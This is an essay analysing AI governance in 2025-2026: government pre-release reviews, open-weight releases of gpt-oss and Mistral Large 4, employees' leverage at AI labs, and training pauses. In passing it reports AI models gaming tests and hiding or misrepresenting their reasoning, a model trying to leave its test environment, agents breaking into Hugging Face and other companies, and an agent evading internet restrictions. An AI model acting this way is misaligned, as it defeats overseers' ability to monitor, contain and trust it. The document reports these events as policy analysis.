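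Finding the flaw is likely to be harder. Thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's launch missed a weakness that Amazon's researchers reported two days after the model came out. Before the GPT-5.6 preview began, OpenAI ran automated searches for ways around the model's safeguards, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single high-end chip. Callahan (2026) reports in a trade-press article, *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, that the UK institute still found methods that worked generally, and that OpenAI released the model anyway.

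A preview brings in more people, but trusted partners are there to use the model and have little reason to attack it. OpenAI kept employing outside specialists to attack the model during the preview. A government that wanted to find flaws sooner could ask for more of these specialists, including teams from rival companies, and might gain more from them than from extra weeks before release.

A thirty-day window also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can add a classifier or restrict access in that time. Removing an ability that a model acquired in pretraining could require months of further training, and testers might not even be able to establish in thirty days that the danger exists. The laboratory trial on biological risks that Anthropic supported took so long that newer models had overtaken the ones it tested. Cyber abilities, the subject of the executive order, are quicker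 to measure because testers can have a model attack a copy of a real system and see whether it gets in.

Nor does a review before release cover earlier internal use, a gap that developers later discussed filling with embedded evaluators.

The most realistic result of a 30-day review is therefore a decision about who should have the model first. If testers found it more dangerous than its developer had thought, the developer could start with a small group and widen access as the safeguards improved, but everyone else would have to wait. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues' *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns companies that depend on new models that they may have to wait for new capabilities. This would still be less disruptive than what Fable 5's customers went through, because a business cannot have built its products around a model it has never used.

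### The power to choose customers

Officials who decide which organisations get a powerful model first can reward friends and punish critics. An early user of GPT-5.6 could find and repair weaknesses in its own software before its competitors did the same, or write programs faster than they could. The companies left out had no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to.

Officials could also favour one developer over another, and the administration's record with Anthropic makes that worry reasonable. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian". Tom's Hardware reports that a new CAISI director, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

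The main reply is that somebody has to choose the customers in any limited release. A developer choosing alone can favour its largest accounts, and it may know less than the intelligence agencies about a customer's foreign connections. Officials suspected Anthropic of making that kind of mistake when it expanded access to Mythos. GPT-5.6's early users also had their advantage for less than two weeks.

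That reply supports letting the government object to particular customers on security grounds, but not requiring officials to approve every customer or keeping the criteria secret. Officials could have published the criteria in advance and the partners' names afterwards at little risk to security. Keeping the test questions secret is easier to defend, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold.

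The confidential framework has drawn a similar complaint. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies that attended the briefing know what reviewers want. A small developer that did not attend would have to decide whether to submit a model without knowing the standard, and would be less able to withstand a month's delay if it guessed wrong.

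### Later launches under the framework

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, for review before its release in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Altman called the process "productive" and said close work with the American and British institutes would become more important as models improved. He sounded much happier than in June. He may have preferred a settled procedure, or seen little advantage in criticising officials who would also review his next model.

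Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the review changed anything about Astra. As of 10 September, the framework was still confidential, and neither the companies nor the administration had to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one had taken place. Under the same rules, Google could submit Gemini 4 Argon for testing before launch through its agreement with CAISI, but it did not have to tell the public whether it had done so or what the testers found.

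## Open-weight releases: gpt-oss and Mistral Large 4

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and repair it because the model ran on Anthropic's servers. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this, so outsiders have to win any safety terms for those weights before publication. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its safety tests, and it adopted about half of METR's recommendations. In October 2026 the French developer Mistral let security companies and public authorities test Mistral Large 4 for about three weeks before publishing the weights. No public evidence shows that any of them asked for a safety change. Comparable Chinese models were already available for download, so delaying this one would have prevented little.

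### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model or fix a weakness for every user at once. It also stops seeing what people do with the model. Anthropic promised the US government in June 2026 that it would report malicious activity, but it could not keep such a promise if people ran its models on their own machines. It also could not close a criminal's account or reserve the riskiest functions for trusted customers.

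Many safeguards also stop working once a model's weights are released. Fable 5 came back with a classifier that screens requests on Anthropic's servers, but someone who downloads a model can run it without a classifier. Refusals trained into a model do come with the weights, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose.

The developer may give up legal control as well. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and redistribute the models. OpenAI cannot revoke that licence for anyone who follows its terms.

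### The misuse tests on gpt-oss

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a safety test of open weights should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify them. It therefore made private versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on exercises from hacking competitions.

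Even then, the model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", the lower of the two danger levels in its safety policy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one open model from another developer scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models, and said the results contributed to the decision to release it.

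The tests could show only the capabilities that OpenAI's methods brought out in 2025. People can keep training the published weights for as long as copies exist, and better techniques may bring out more. OpenAI also assumed that attackers would have limited resources. The dangers it considered did not include a biology start-up retraining the model extensively and publishing the result for others to build on.

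### What the reviewers won

OpenAI brought in reviewers before it had finished the experiments. It gave them an early draft of the paper and the results of trying the method on o4-mini, another of its models. According to METR (2025), OpenAI wanted recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve the tests and could take effect within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

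METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, so it turned down the other eight. METR's table lists only eight as implemented, perhaps because METR classed another as partly addressed.

| Subject of the recommendation | Made | Implemented, on METR's count | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
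| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

Some of the changes could have affected the verdict. On three of OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 had already beaten the human experts' score. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, so METR thought its result might decide whether a model counted as High. After METR asked for further checks, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also trained gpt-oss on similar material to see how much practice would raise its score.

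METR got much less when it asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process", and later said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. Outsiders can therefore see the model's results but not what results would have led OpenAI to hold it back.

METR could not block the release, and its confidentiality agreement let OpenAI approve its published account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same. But OpenAI had reason to listen to METR, because it could not correct a mistake after releasing the weights, and because its model card listed the recommendations it had rejected, which made it a little awkward to dismiss a good one.

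The review is encouraging evidence that advisers can get better tests before an irreversible step, at least when the developer wants their advice and can act on it in three weeks. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could have won a more demanding term. OpenAI decided which recommendations counted as relevant, and the most demanding one, not publishing, was never up for discussion.

### Mistral's three weeks

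Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on its own servers on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* gave the release date for the weights as 27 October. Mistral published them on 29 October, two days after that date but within its deadline.

During the preview, Mistral planned to monitor public use and block malicious requests automatically. It offered security companies, approved partners and public authorities a separate service with lighter moderation and more of the model's hacking abilities. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral described the testers only as governments and enterprises. She reported only one request from them, for more control over how long the model reasons before answering,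 and Mistral added two settings in response. Mistral did name one company that had tested the model, the American contractor Booz Allen, and quoted its praise for how well and cheaply the model found flaws in code.

Authorities may have raised safety concerns in private, and there was at least one obvious reason to do so. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that Mistral had expected and prevented this, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*.

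Mistral also kept training the model during testing, until it published the weights. The model's score on one test of coding agents rose from 28% to 41% in those three weeks, so anyone who examined the preview in the first week had not tested the version that people would download. Mistral reports that the final version refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, slightly more than the preview did. A copy that someone has fine-tuned to comply could refuse far fewer.

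ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete, but Mistral promised them in its announcement by the end of the month without making the tests a condition. A tester who found a serious problem would therefore have had to persuade Mistral to break a public promise. The authorities best placed to object had reasons to want the release. The European Commission could have restricted the model by law, but it also wanted Europe to depend less on American and Chinese AI. The French armed forces ministry had signed an agreement with Mistral in January and stood to gain from a model that was good at cybersecurity.

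### When similar weights are already public

An attacker who could not get Mistral Large 4 could have used another open model. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher than the Large 4 preview on the general index run by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. On the firm's cyber index, the preview scored 50, the same as one Chinese open model, while another scored 56. The preview had the best result on only one of that index's three tests.

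So the outsiders had a clear opportunity to bargain but weak leverage. Blocking the release would have prevented little harm and hurt Mistral and its customers, including some of the authorities, so a threat to block it would have been hard to believe.

Blocking a model that is ahead of every other open one would achieve more, but only until another developer published an equally capable model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. With that lag, if a dangerous ability appeared in a closed model in January, the first open model to match it might be ready in May. If a government blocked that open model and another developer published a similar one in July, the block would have delayed open access to the ability by two months. To delay it longer, the government would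 have to block both models.

A two-month lag could still be valuable if defenders used the hosted model to find and repair weak software in the meantime. The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. An average over general abilities is therefore a poor guide to how soon an open model could help someone make a biological weapon.

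The argument that similar models are already available can also justify a long series of releases that are dangerous in combination. Each model may add very little danger to those already public, then become part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by also testing gpt-oss against a fixed level of danger. But a fixed level can be too strict. If an equally capable model is already public, a developer that withholds its own loses customers and protects hardly anyone. A fixed level is most useful for the first open model that would cross it, because withholding that model can still prevent harm.

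### The case for open release

A developer can end METR's access to its hosted models, but evaluators of open-weight models don't depend on the developer for access. Anyone with enough computing power can test a published model, examine its internals and report what they find without asking permission. However, they find faults after publication, when the developer can no longer repair every copy, so their work may improve the safety of the next model more than that of the one they examined.

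Publishing the weights also increases competition. Other companies can run the same model on their own servers, so its developer cannot charge much more than they do. Customers can adapt the model to their needs and keep their data to themselves.

Mistral mainly emphasizes independence from a few suppliers. Stock told Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, that continuity was the main request from customers in regulated industries, who worried that they could lose access to closed models. The US order against Anthropic in June had shown that this could happen within hours. Mistral profits from this fear, but the fear is reasonable. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, whose safeguards blocked much of the work, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese developer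 Z.ai.

Customers therefore value Mistral's inability to withdraw an open model, which is also what makes the release dangerous. Stock said that once the model was out, "it’s impossible to contain access", according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. An outsider who asked Mistral to keep the power to withdraw its model would be asking it to give up one of its main selling points, so it is more realistic to ask for time before publication.

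A new European model may also help defenders more than attackers. Stock questioned whether businesses could trust Chinese models, and some businesses that share his doubts will have gained a usable open model for the first time. Attackers already had the Chinese models and are less likely to care where a model comes from.

### A fixed interval before publication

A government could require developers to offer a model only on their own servers for a fixed period, say 60 days, before publishing its weights. Customers could use the model in the meantime, and the developer could still restrict it if something went wrong. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at launch, Amazon's report of a weakness two days later would have come too late for Anthropic to restrict the model.

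The interval would have to allow time for repairs as well as testing. Mistral's lasted 23 days, only five more than Anthropic needed to get the order against Fable 5 lifted. Anthropic's remedy was a classifier, which would not protect published weights. Making the weights safer could require retraining and take much longer.

Waiting is most useful when someone uses the time to learn, so the rule would also need to say what happens during the wait. Testers should be able to fine-tune the model, because a monitored service may reveal little about what attackers could do with their own copies. Serious attackers might also avoid the service and wait for the weights. The developer would have to stop changing the model, or at least give testers time with the final version. Otherwise it could meet the requirement with an early version and then publish a much more capable one.

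An interval fixed by law would prevent a developer from shortening the tests when a competitor was about to publish. If it applied to every developer, none would fall behind another by waiting. But a European rule could not easily stop a Chinese developer from publishing abroad, and Europeans could download that model the same day. A 60-day wait would also be long compared with Epoch AI's four-month lag between open models and the best closed ones. It would extend that lag to about six months for models that would otherwise have been open at launch. A small laboratory or a university might not have the servers to host a large model.

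Limiting the rule to models that would clearly exceed what is already public would reduce these drawbacks. Mistral Large 4 would probably have been exempt, based on the scores available in October. Someone independent of the developer would still have to compare each new model with existing ones before release, because the developer has an interest in finding that its model adds little.

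## Employees' bargaining power at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

The companies and authorities that tested Mistral's model could do little to stop Mistral from publishing the weights. A developer's own employees can do more, because the company needs them to train, test and repair its models, and they can stop work without a court order. They also know about models that outsiders have never seen. Yet employees threatened to leave en masse in only one of four prominent episodes since 2023, and they did it to get their chief executive back. When they were worried about how companies would use or develop AI, they signed letters or talked to a reporter, which put much less pressure on their employers.

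| Episode | What staff wanted | How many took part | What was pending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Their chief executive back and a new board | More than 700 of about 770 | A sale of employees' shares | Both, within five days |
| Google and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Refusal of the military uses that Anthropic had refused | Hundreds | A Pentagon deadline for Anthropic | OpenAI signed a contract and the Pentagon penalised Anthropic |
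| Several developers, July 2026 | US government support for ways to slow AI development | Over 1,100 at launch | The automation of AI research, with no fixed date | Backing from senior executives, but no promise to slow down |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, November 2026 | No joint demand | More than two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies | New models, just after Anthropic's stock listing | No general halt to releases or training |

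### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter warning that they might move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

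The employees' threat to leave OpenAI worked because the board would have been left in control of a company with almost no staff, while the employees had somewhere else to go. They also had money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed. Since more than nine in ten employees signed, nobody risked much by joining. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, would have had to persuade researchers to leave one at a time.

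The staff used this power to overrule the nonprofit's board, which was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. They did not ask for a safety term. But the directors never said they had dismissed Altman over a particular safety dispute, so the letter doesn't show that the staff cared little about safety.

OpenAI's employees would have found it much harder to win a six-month delay to a new model. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's products and had little reason to hire people who refused to build them. A delay could also have lowered the price of the shares employees were about to sell, and they would have disagreed about whether it was necessary. The episode shows that staff can defeat a board within days when they are nearly unanimous, which they rarely are about safety.

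### A Pentagon deadline and a rival supplier

Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on military use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, with a deadline of Friday 27 February. Anthropic refused, although officials threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of a company's products.

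Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same uses. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to win over each company by making it fear that another would give in. But within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own contract with the Pentagon. In March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Altman criticised the designation and said that OpenAI's contract contained similar limits, though observers disagreed about how well its wording protected those limits.

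A hypothetical example shows why OpenAI's decision mattered so much. Suppose the Pentagon valued a year's use of the best model, Anthropic's, at $100 million and the second-best at $90 million, and would pay the same price for either. Anthropic's refusal would cost the Pentagon up to $100 million if no other developer would supply a model, but only $10 million once a competitor agreed to supply the second-best. Anthropic's staff could not influence whether a competitor agreed, but staff at Google and OpenAI could, so the letter's organisers were appealing to the right people.

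The signatories did not, however, threaten to stop work if their leaders ignored them. OpenAI could therefore sign the contract and expect little worse than embarrassment and perhaps a few resignations. By refusing, it would have lost a customer that might have turned to another developer. Changing these incentives would have required believable threats from enough employees at every plausible supplier, because the Pentagon needed only one company to agree.

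Pessimists also concluded from the dispute that the letter was the most employees could hope to achieve. The staff lost despite having a clear moral question, an obvious opponent and support across companies, and few people would organise a petition about a technical matter such as how to test a model for deception.

### The July letter

Four months later, many more people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter on a fairly technical subject. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced the letter in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, and wrote that about 1,337 people had signed it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were among them, as were chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

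The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wanted society to be able to gain time, but said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

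Some of the signatories' bosses had signed the letter too, so staff were not really bargaining with their employers. The Pentagon letter had failed because each company could expect a rival to take its place, and the signatories were asking the government to solve that problem. Nobody promised to stop work if the government did nothing, and the letter did not commit any company to slow down. How much of the workforce it represented is also unclear, but even if every signatory had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a quarter of its staff.

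The letter's broad wording attracted people who wanted different things. Thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes signatory Dean Ball, who had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Another signatory, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, thought there was roughly a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. He wanted time to build up independent auditing of AI companies, study how models work internally and develop stronger controls. A government could satisfy Ball and still leave Thomas very worried. The letter also set no date and described no particular tools, so nobody could easily show that officials had failed to deliver.

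Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought employees should go further. He believed it was no longer rational for anyone at a leading developer to do research on making models more capable. He thought each person or company that stops makes it easier for the next to stop, so he rejected the common argument that a company stopping alone just hands the lead to others. He acknowledged that his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. It also depends on whether others would follow, and the Pentagon dispute is a discouraging precedent. Thezvi did not yet agree with Irving but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

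The letter helped outsiders. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding a pause, and cited their companies' own top scientists. He overstated the scientists' request by describing it as a call for a "pause button", when they had asked for the ability to slow down later. He also quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, which the company had dropped six months earlier. But a company can dismiss a senator's fears more easily than those of its own chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work that summer, though break-ins by their own models gave them other reasons to.

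### Doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' newest internal models could be safely released. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Developers train these models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and as the models improve, they also get better at cheating on them. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or misrepresented it, so researchers could no longer rely on reading it to catch bad behaviour.

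Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate about whether to keep future models inside the companies. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would put profit first.

A company cannot make a deal with anonymous sources who have no common demand, and such sources cannot credibly threaten to leave together. But employees give up much less by speaking anonymously than by resigning, and regulators and investors can learn from them what to ask about. Mills did not say whether the listing had influenced anyone's decision to talk.

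In reply, OpenAI said it already had new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic mentioned a delay to a recent pretraining run. Neither company announced a general halt, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them. The next day, OpenAI began offering a version of Sol in ChatGPT. The sources were worried about different models, so these launches do not show that OpenAI ignored their concerns.

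It is also doubtful whether keeping the models internal would make people safer. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", much as METR had argued in 2025. Employees who won this demand would be almost the only people who could warn the public about the most capable systems, so they would also need to ask for outside inspection.

### Whether employees are losing their leverage

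After the Pentagon dispute, some people who follow AI safety argued that employees had about twelve months of influence left. A threat to leave works only if the company cannot easily replace the people who make it, and AI was learning to do their jobs. If AI could already do 40% of a junior safety researcher's work, and that share kept climbing, safety researchers might be scarce for only another 12 to 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, and the new shareholders would want launches on schedule. They concluded that employees should use their remaining influence to build safety into arrangements that would outlast it, such as customer contracts, certification and insurance.

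Critics raised different objections to this argument. One thought safety researchers had never had any leverage, because companies might be paying for their work mainly to keep their best capabilities researchers happy. If so, automating safety research would change little, and the balance of power would shift only when AI could replace those capabilities researchers. Another critic said it was plainly false that safety researchers had no leverage. A third doubted there would ever be a time when AI could do such complex work on its own and human safety research still mattered.

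The 2023 episode gives the first critic some support, since the threat came from nearly the whole company rather than from its safety staff. But the same reasoning suggests that safety researchers could gain influence by persuading the colleagues whose departure would hurt the company most. Some of those colleagues signed the July letter, which made a safety request.

#### How much of the work AI can do

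Anthropic's own measurements support the claim that AI is taking over some of its employees' work. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the figure deserves some caution, but a moderate error would still leave a large increase.

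Clark describes an experiment that shows what the figure leaves out. Researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions had Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both. Claude could do the engineering, but it settled on a few approaches too early, did not respond to feedback on the design of its experiments and struggled to abandon ideas that were not working.

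Two papers are a tiny sample, the graders may have favoured their own way of answering the question, and Anthropic has released better models since. But when Anthropic earlier tried to automate part of its safety research, the agents also needed a person to suggest good directions, and otherwise failed to explore creative ideas.

In a test of rebuilding software without seeing its code, Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR, which designed the test, estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. A strike by programmers would do less harm to a company with such a tool than it would have done to OpenAI in 2023.

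These results suggest that leverage will concentrate in fewer people before it disappears. Suppose ten researchers contribute equally to a project, so one resignation slows it by a tenth. If agents take over most of the engineering and four people direct the same project, one resignation slows it by a quarter. Each of the four has more leverage, and the six who no longer work on it have almost none. But if agents also helped a newcomer catch up, the company could replace one of the four more quickly, which would reduce their leverage.

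This would favour quiet negotiation by a few senior researchers over mass letters, and the outcome would depend heavily on what those researchers believe. In July, many of them seemed to want a slowdown only if everyone slowed down.

The twelve-month estimate therefore looks too precise, but the direction is right for much of the workforce. Thezvi reads Anthropic's share filing as telling investors that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also warns in the filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If this happens, employees will lose bargaining power just as they have more to bargain over. Fewer people will also see what the models are doing day to day, so fewer could report a problem.

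### What Anthropic's listing changed for its staff

The other half of the argument was that going public would make management answer to shareholders instead of employees. This is less convincing for Anthropic than for an ordinary company, because the founders and the trust can outvote public shareholders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic also warned investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities. An executive who told staff that shareholders would not allow a delay would therefore have a weak excuse.

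The listing gave Anthropic money that it could use to wait out a dispute with its employees, or to afford a delay that they asked for. The company received about $79.4 billion from the offering, and a private placement of shares with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia was to bring in another $26 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*.

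#### Money

Many employees became more patient too. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), the listing was expected to create thousands of paper millionaires. They could not all sell at once. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, current and former employees, along with some directors, officers and other shareholders, could sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day. Further releases would bring the total to about 1.6 billion within 76 days, and more would become available after the annual results. The first batch was worth up to $31 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17.

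An employee with several million dollars in the bank can resign without another job lined up, which makes a threat to leave more believable. But as long as employees hold shares, winning a safety term may cost them money. Suppose a researcher owns $5 million of Anthropic stock and expects a long delay to cut its price by 10%. If she persuades the company to delay, she loses $500,000. If she had already sold four fifths of her shares, she would lose only $100,000.

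Employees are therefore likely to feel the most pressure to keep quiet in the first months after a listing, while they are waiting to sell their shares. Once they have sold, they can afford to speak up or to leave quietly, and if they leave, the company may lose the people who would have argued for caution. Shares they have yet to earn will still give them a reason to stay and to want a higher share price.

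#### Votes

Anthropic also gave employees votes through a special class of stock, Class E, for staff other than the co-founders. The stock carries no claim on profits, and its holders can vote only on limited matters. Thezvi explains that these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity, so two colleagues in the same job can have very different influence. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

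Employees' votes could help or harm safety. The trust exists partly to keep the company to its mission, so employees who voted with the founders to overrule it might remove a restraint, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Employees who sided with the trust could deny the founders the votes they need. They have less power to start something new, which they cannot do without the founders. Their shares also expire when the founders' special share does, so they cannot count on these votes after the founders have gone.

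Anthropic staff have a new place to raise concerns. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works at Anthropic, so the committee would depend on management and staff to tell it what is happening there.

#### Information

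A listed company must regularly report to investors on its business and can face penalties if it misleads them. An employee who knows that a company statement to investors is false can report it confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can pay a reward if the tip leads to large penalties. Employees of private companies can also report fraud, but employees of listed companies have many more official statements to check against what they know.

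This only helps if the company has said something misleading. Anthropic's filing warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so an employee who reported that a model was dangerous might be repeating what investors had already read. The employee would have a stronger case if Anthropic had falsely claimed to have tested a model. A listed company also has more reason to control what its staff say about unreleased models, because the information could move its share price.

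Khaleej Times reports that OpenAI is considering a listing in 2027, which would give its staff more time to bargain. Before the listing, they could ask for votes on safety matters or a protected right to take warnings to the nonprofit's safety committee. OpenAI will need to persuade investors that its researchers will stay, so a joint request from the researchers would be awkward to refuse. But many of them would be making that request while looking forward to selling their own shares.

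## Training pauses and the terms sought before new training runs, July to December 2026

Some of the employees who spoke to reporters in November 2026 wanted their companies to stop training new models. Six days after the resulting story appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in October, so the story cannot have caused it, and nobody outside the company appears to have demanded it. Developers chose most of that year's training pauses themselves and were free to end them, so several people proposed rules that would bind every developer.

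### Why outsiders rarely bargain over a training run

Before a pretraining run begins, there are no weights to steal, no customers depend on the model, and the developer has not yet used the computing time. Stronger security agreed at this point protects the weights from their first day. But outsiders rarely know when to ask, because developers publicise launches and have little reason to say when a run will start. They can also move the date without explaining why. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so outsiders have to ask for conditions on how the company will train and secure it.

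Delaying a training run is also expensive if the chips stand idle. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments come to about $8 billion over six weeks. If a run needed a fifth of that capacity and the company found no other use for it, a six-week delay would waste about $1.6 billion. The real cost is probably much lower, because the company can use the chips for other work. A developer with more customers than it can serve can therefore accept a delay more easily than one that has built a data centre for a single run.

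### Leverage after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their abilities. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September the company paused training of its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns from its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later.

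An incident can give outsiders leverage where the law gives them none, but only if they know about it. A developer that carries on as before risks harsher rules, worried customers and resignations. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Outsiders could not use the incident as leverage during those four months.

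The opportunity to bargain can also pass quickly. METR and others published their findings on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August, and OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later, leaving almost no time to make demands based on them.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) used the break-in to argue in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

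Amodei proposed embedded evaluators at every leading developer, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. This was the easiest part of the plan to match because a company can let evaluators in without slowing down.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The incidents had led most of the leading American developers to promise outsiders access and oversight, but no one had gained the right to delay a training run.

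### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, describes several delays, and some reporters conflated them. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but they apply to a model that Anthropic has not begun to train. The table separates the four measures.

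| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress |
| General release of new frontier models | No date given | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No date given | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls |
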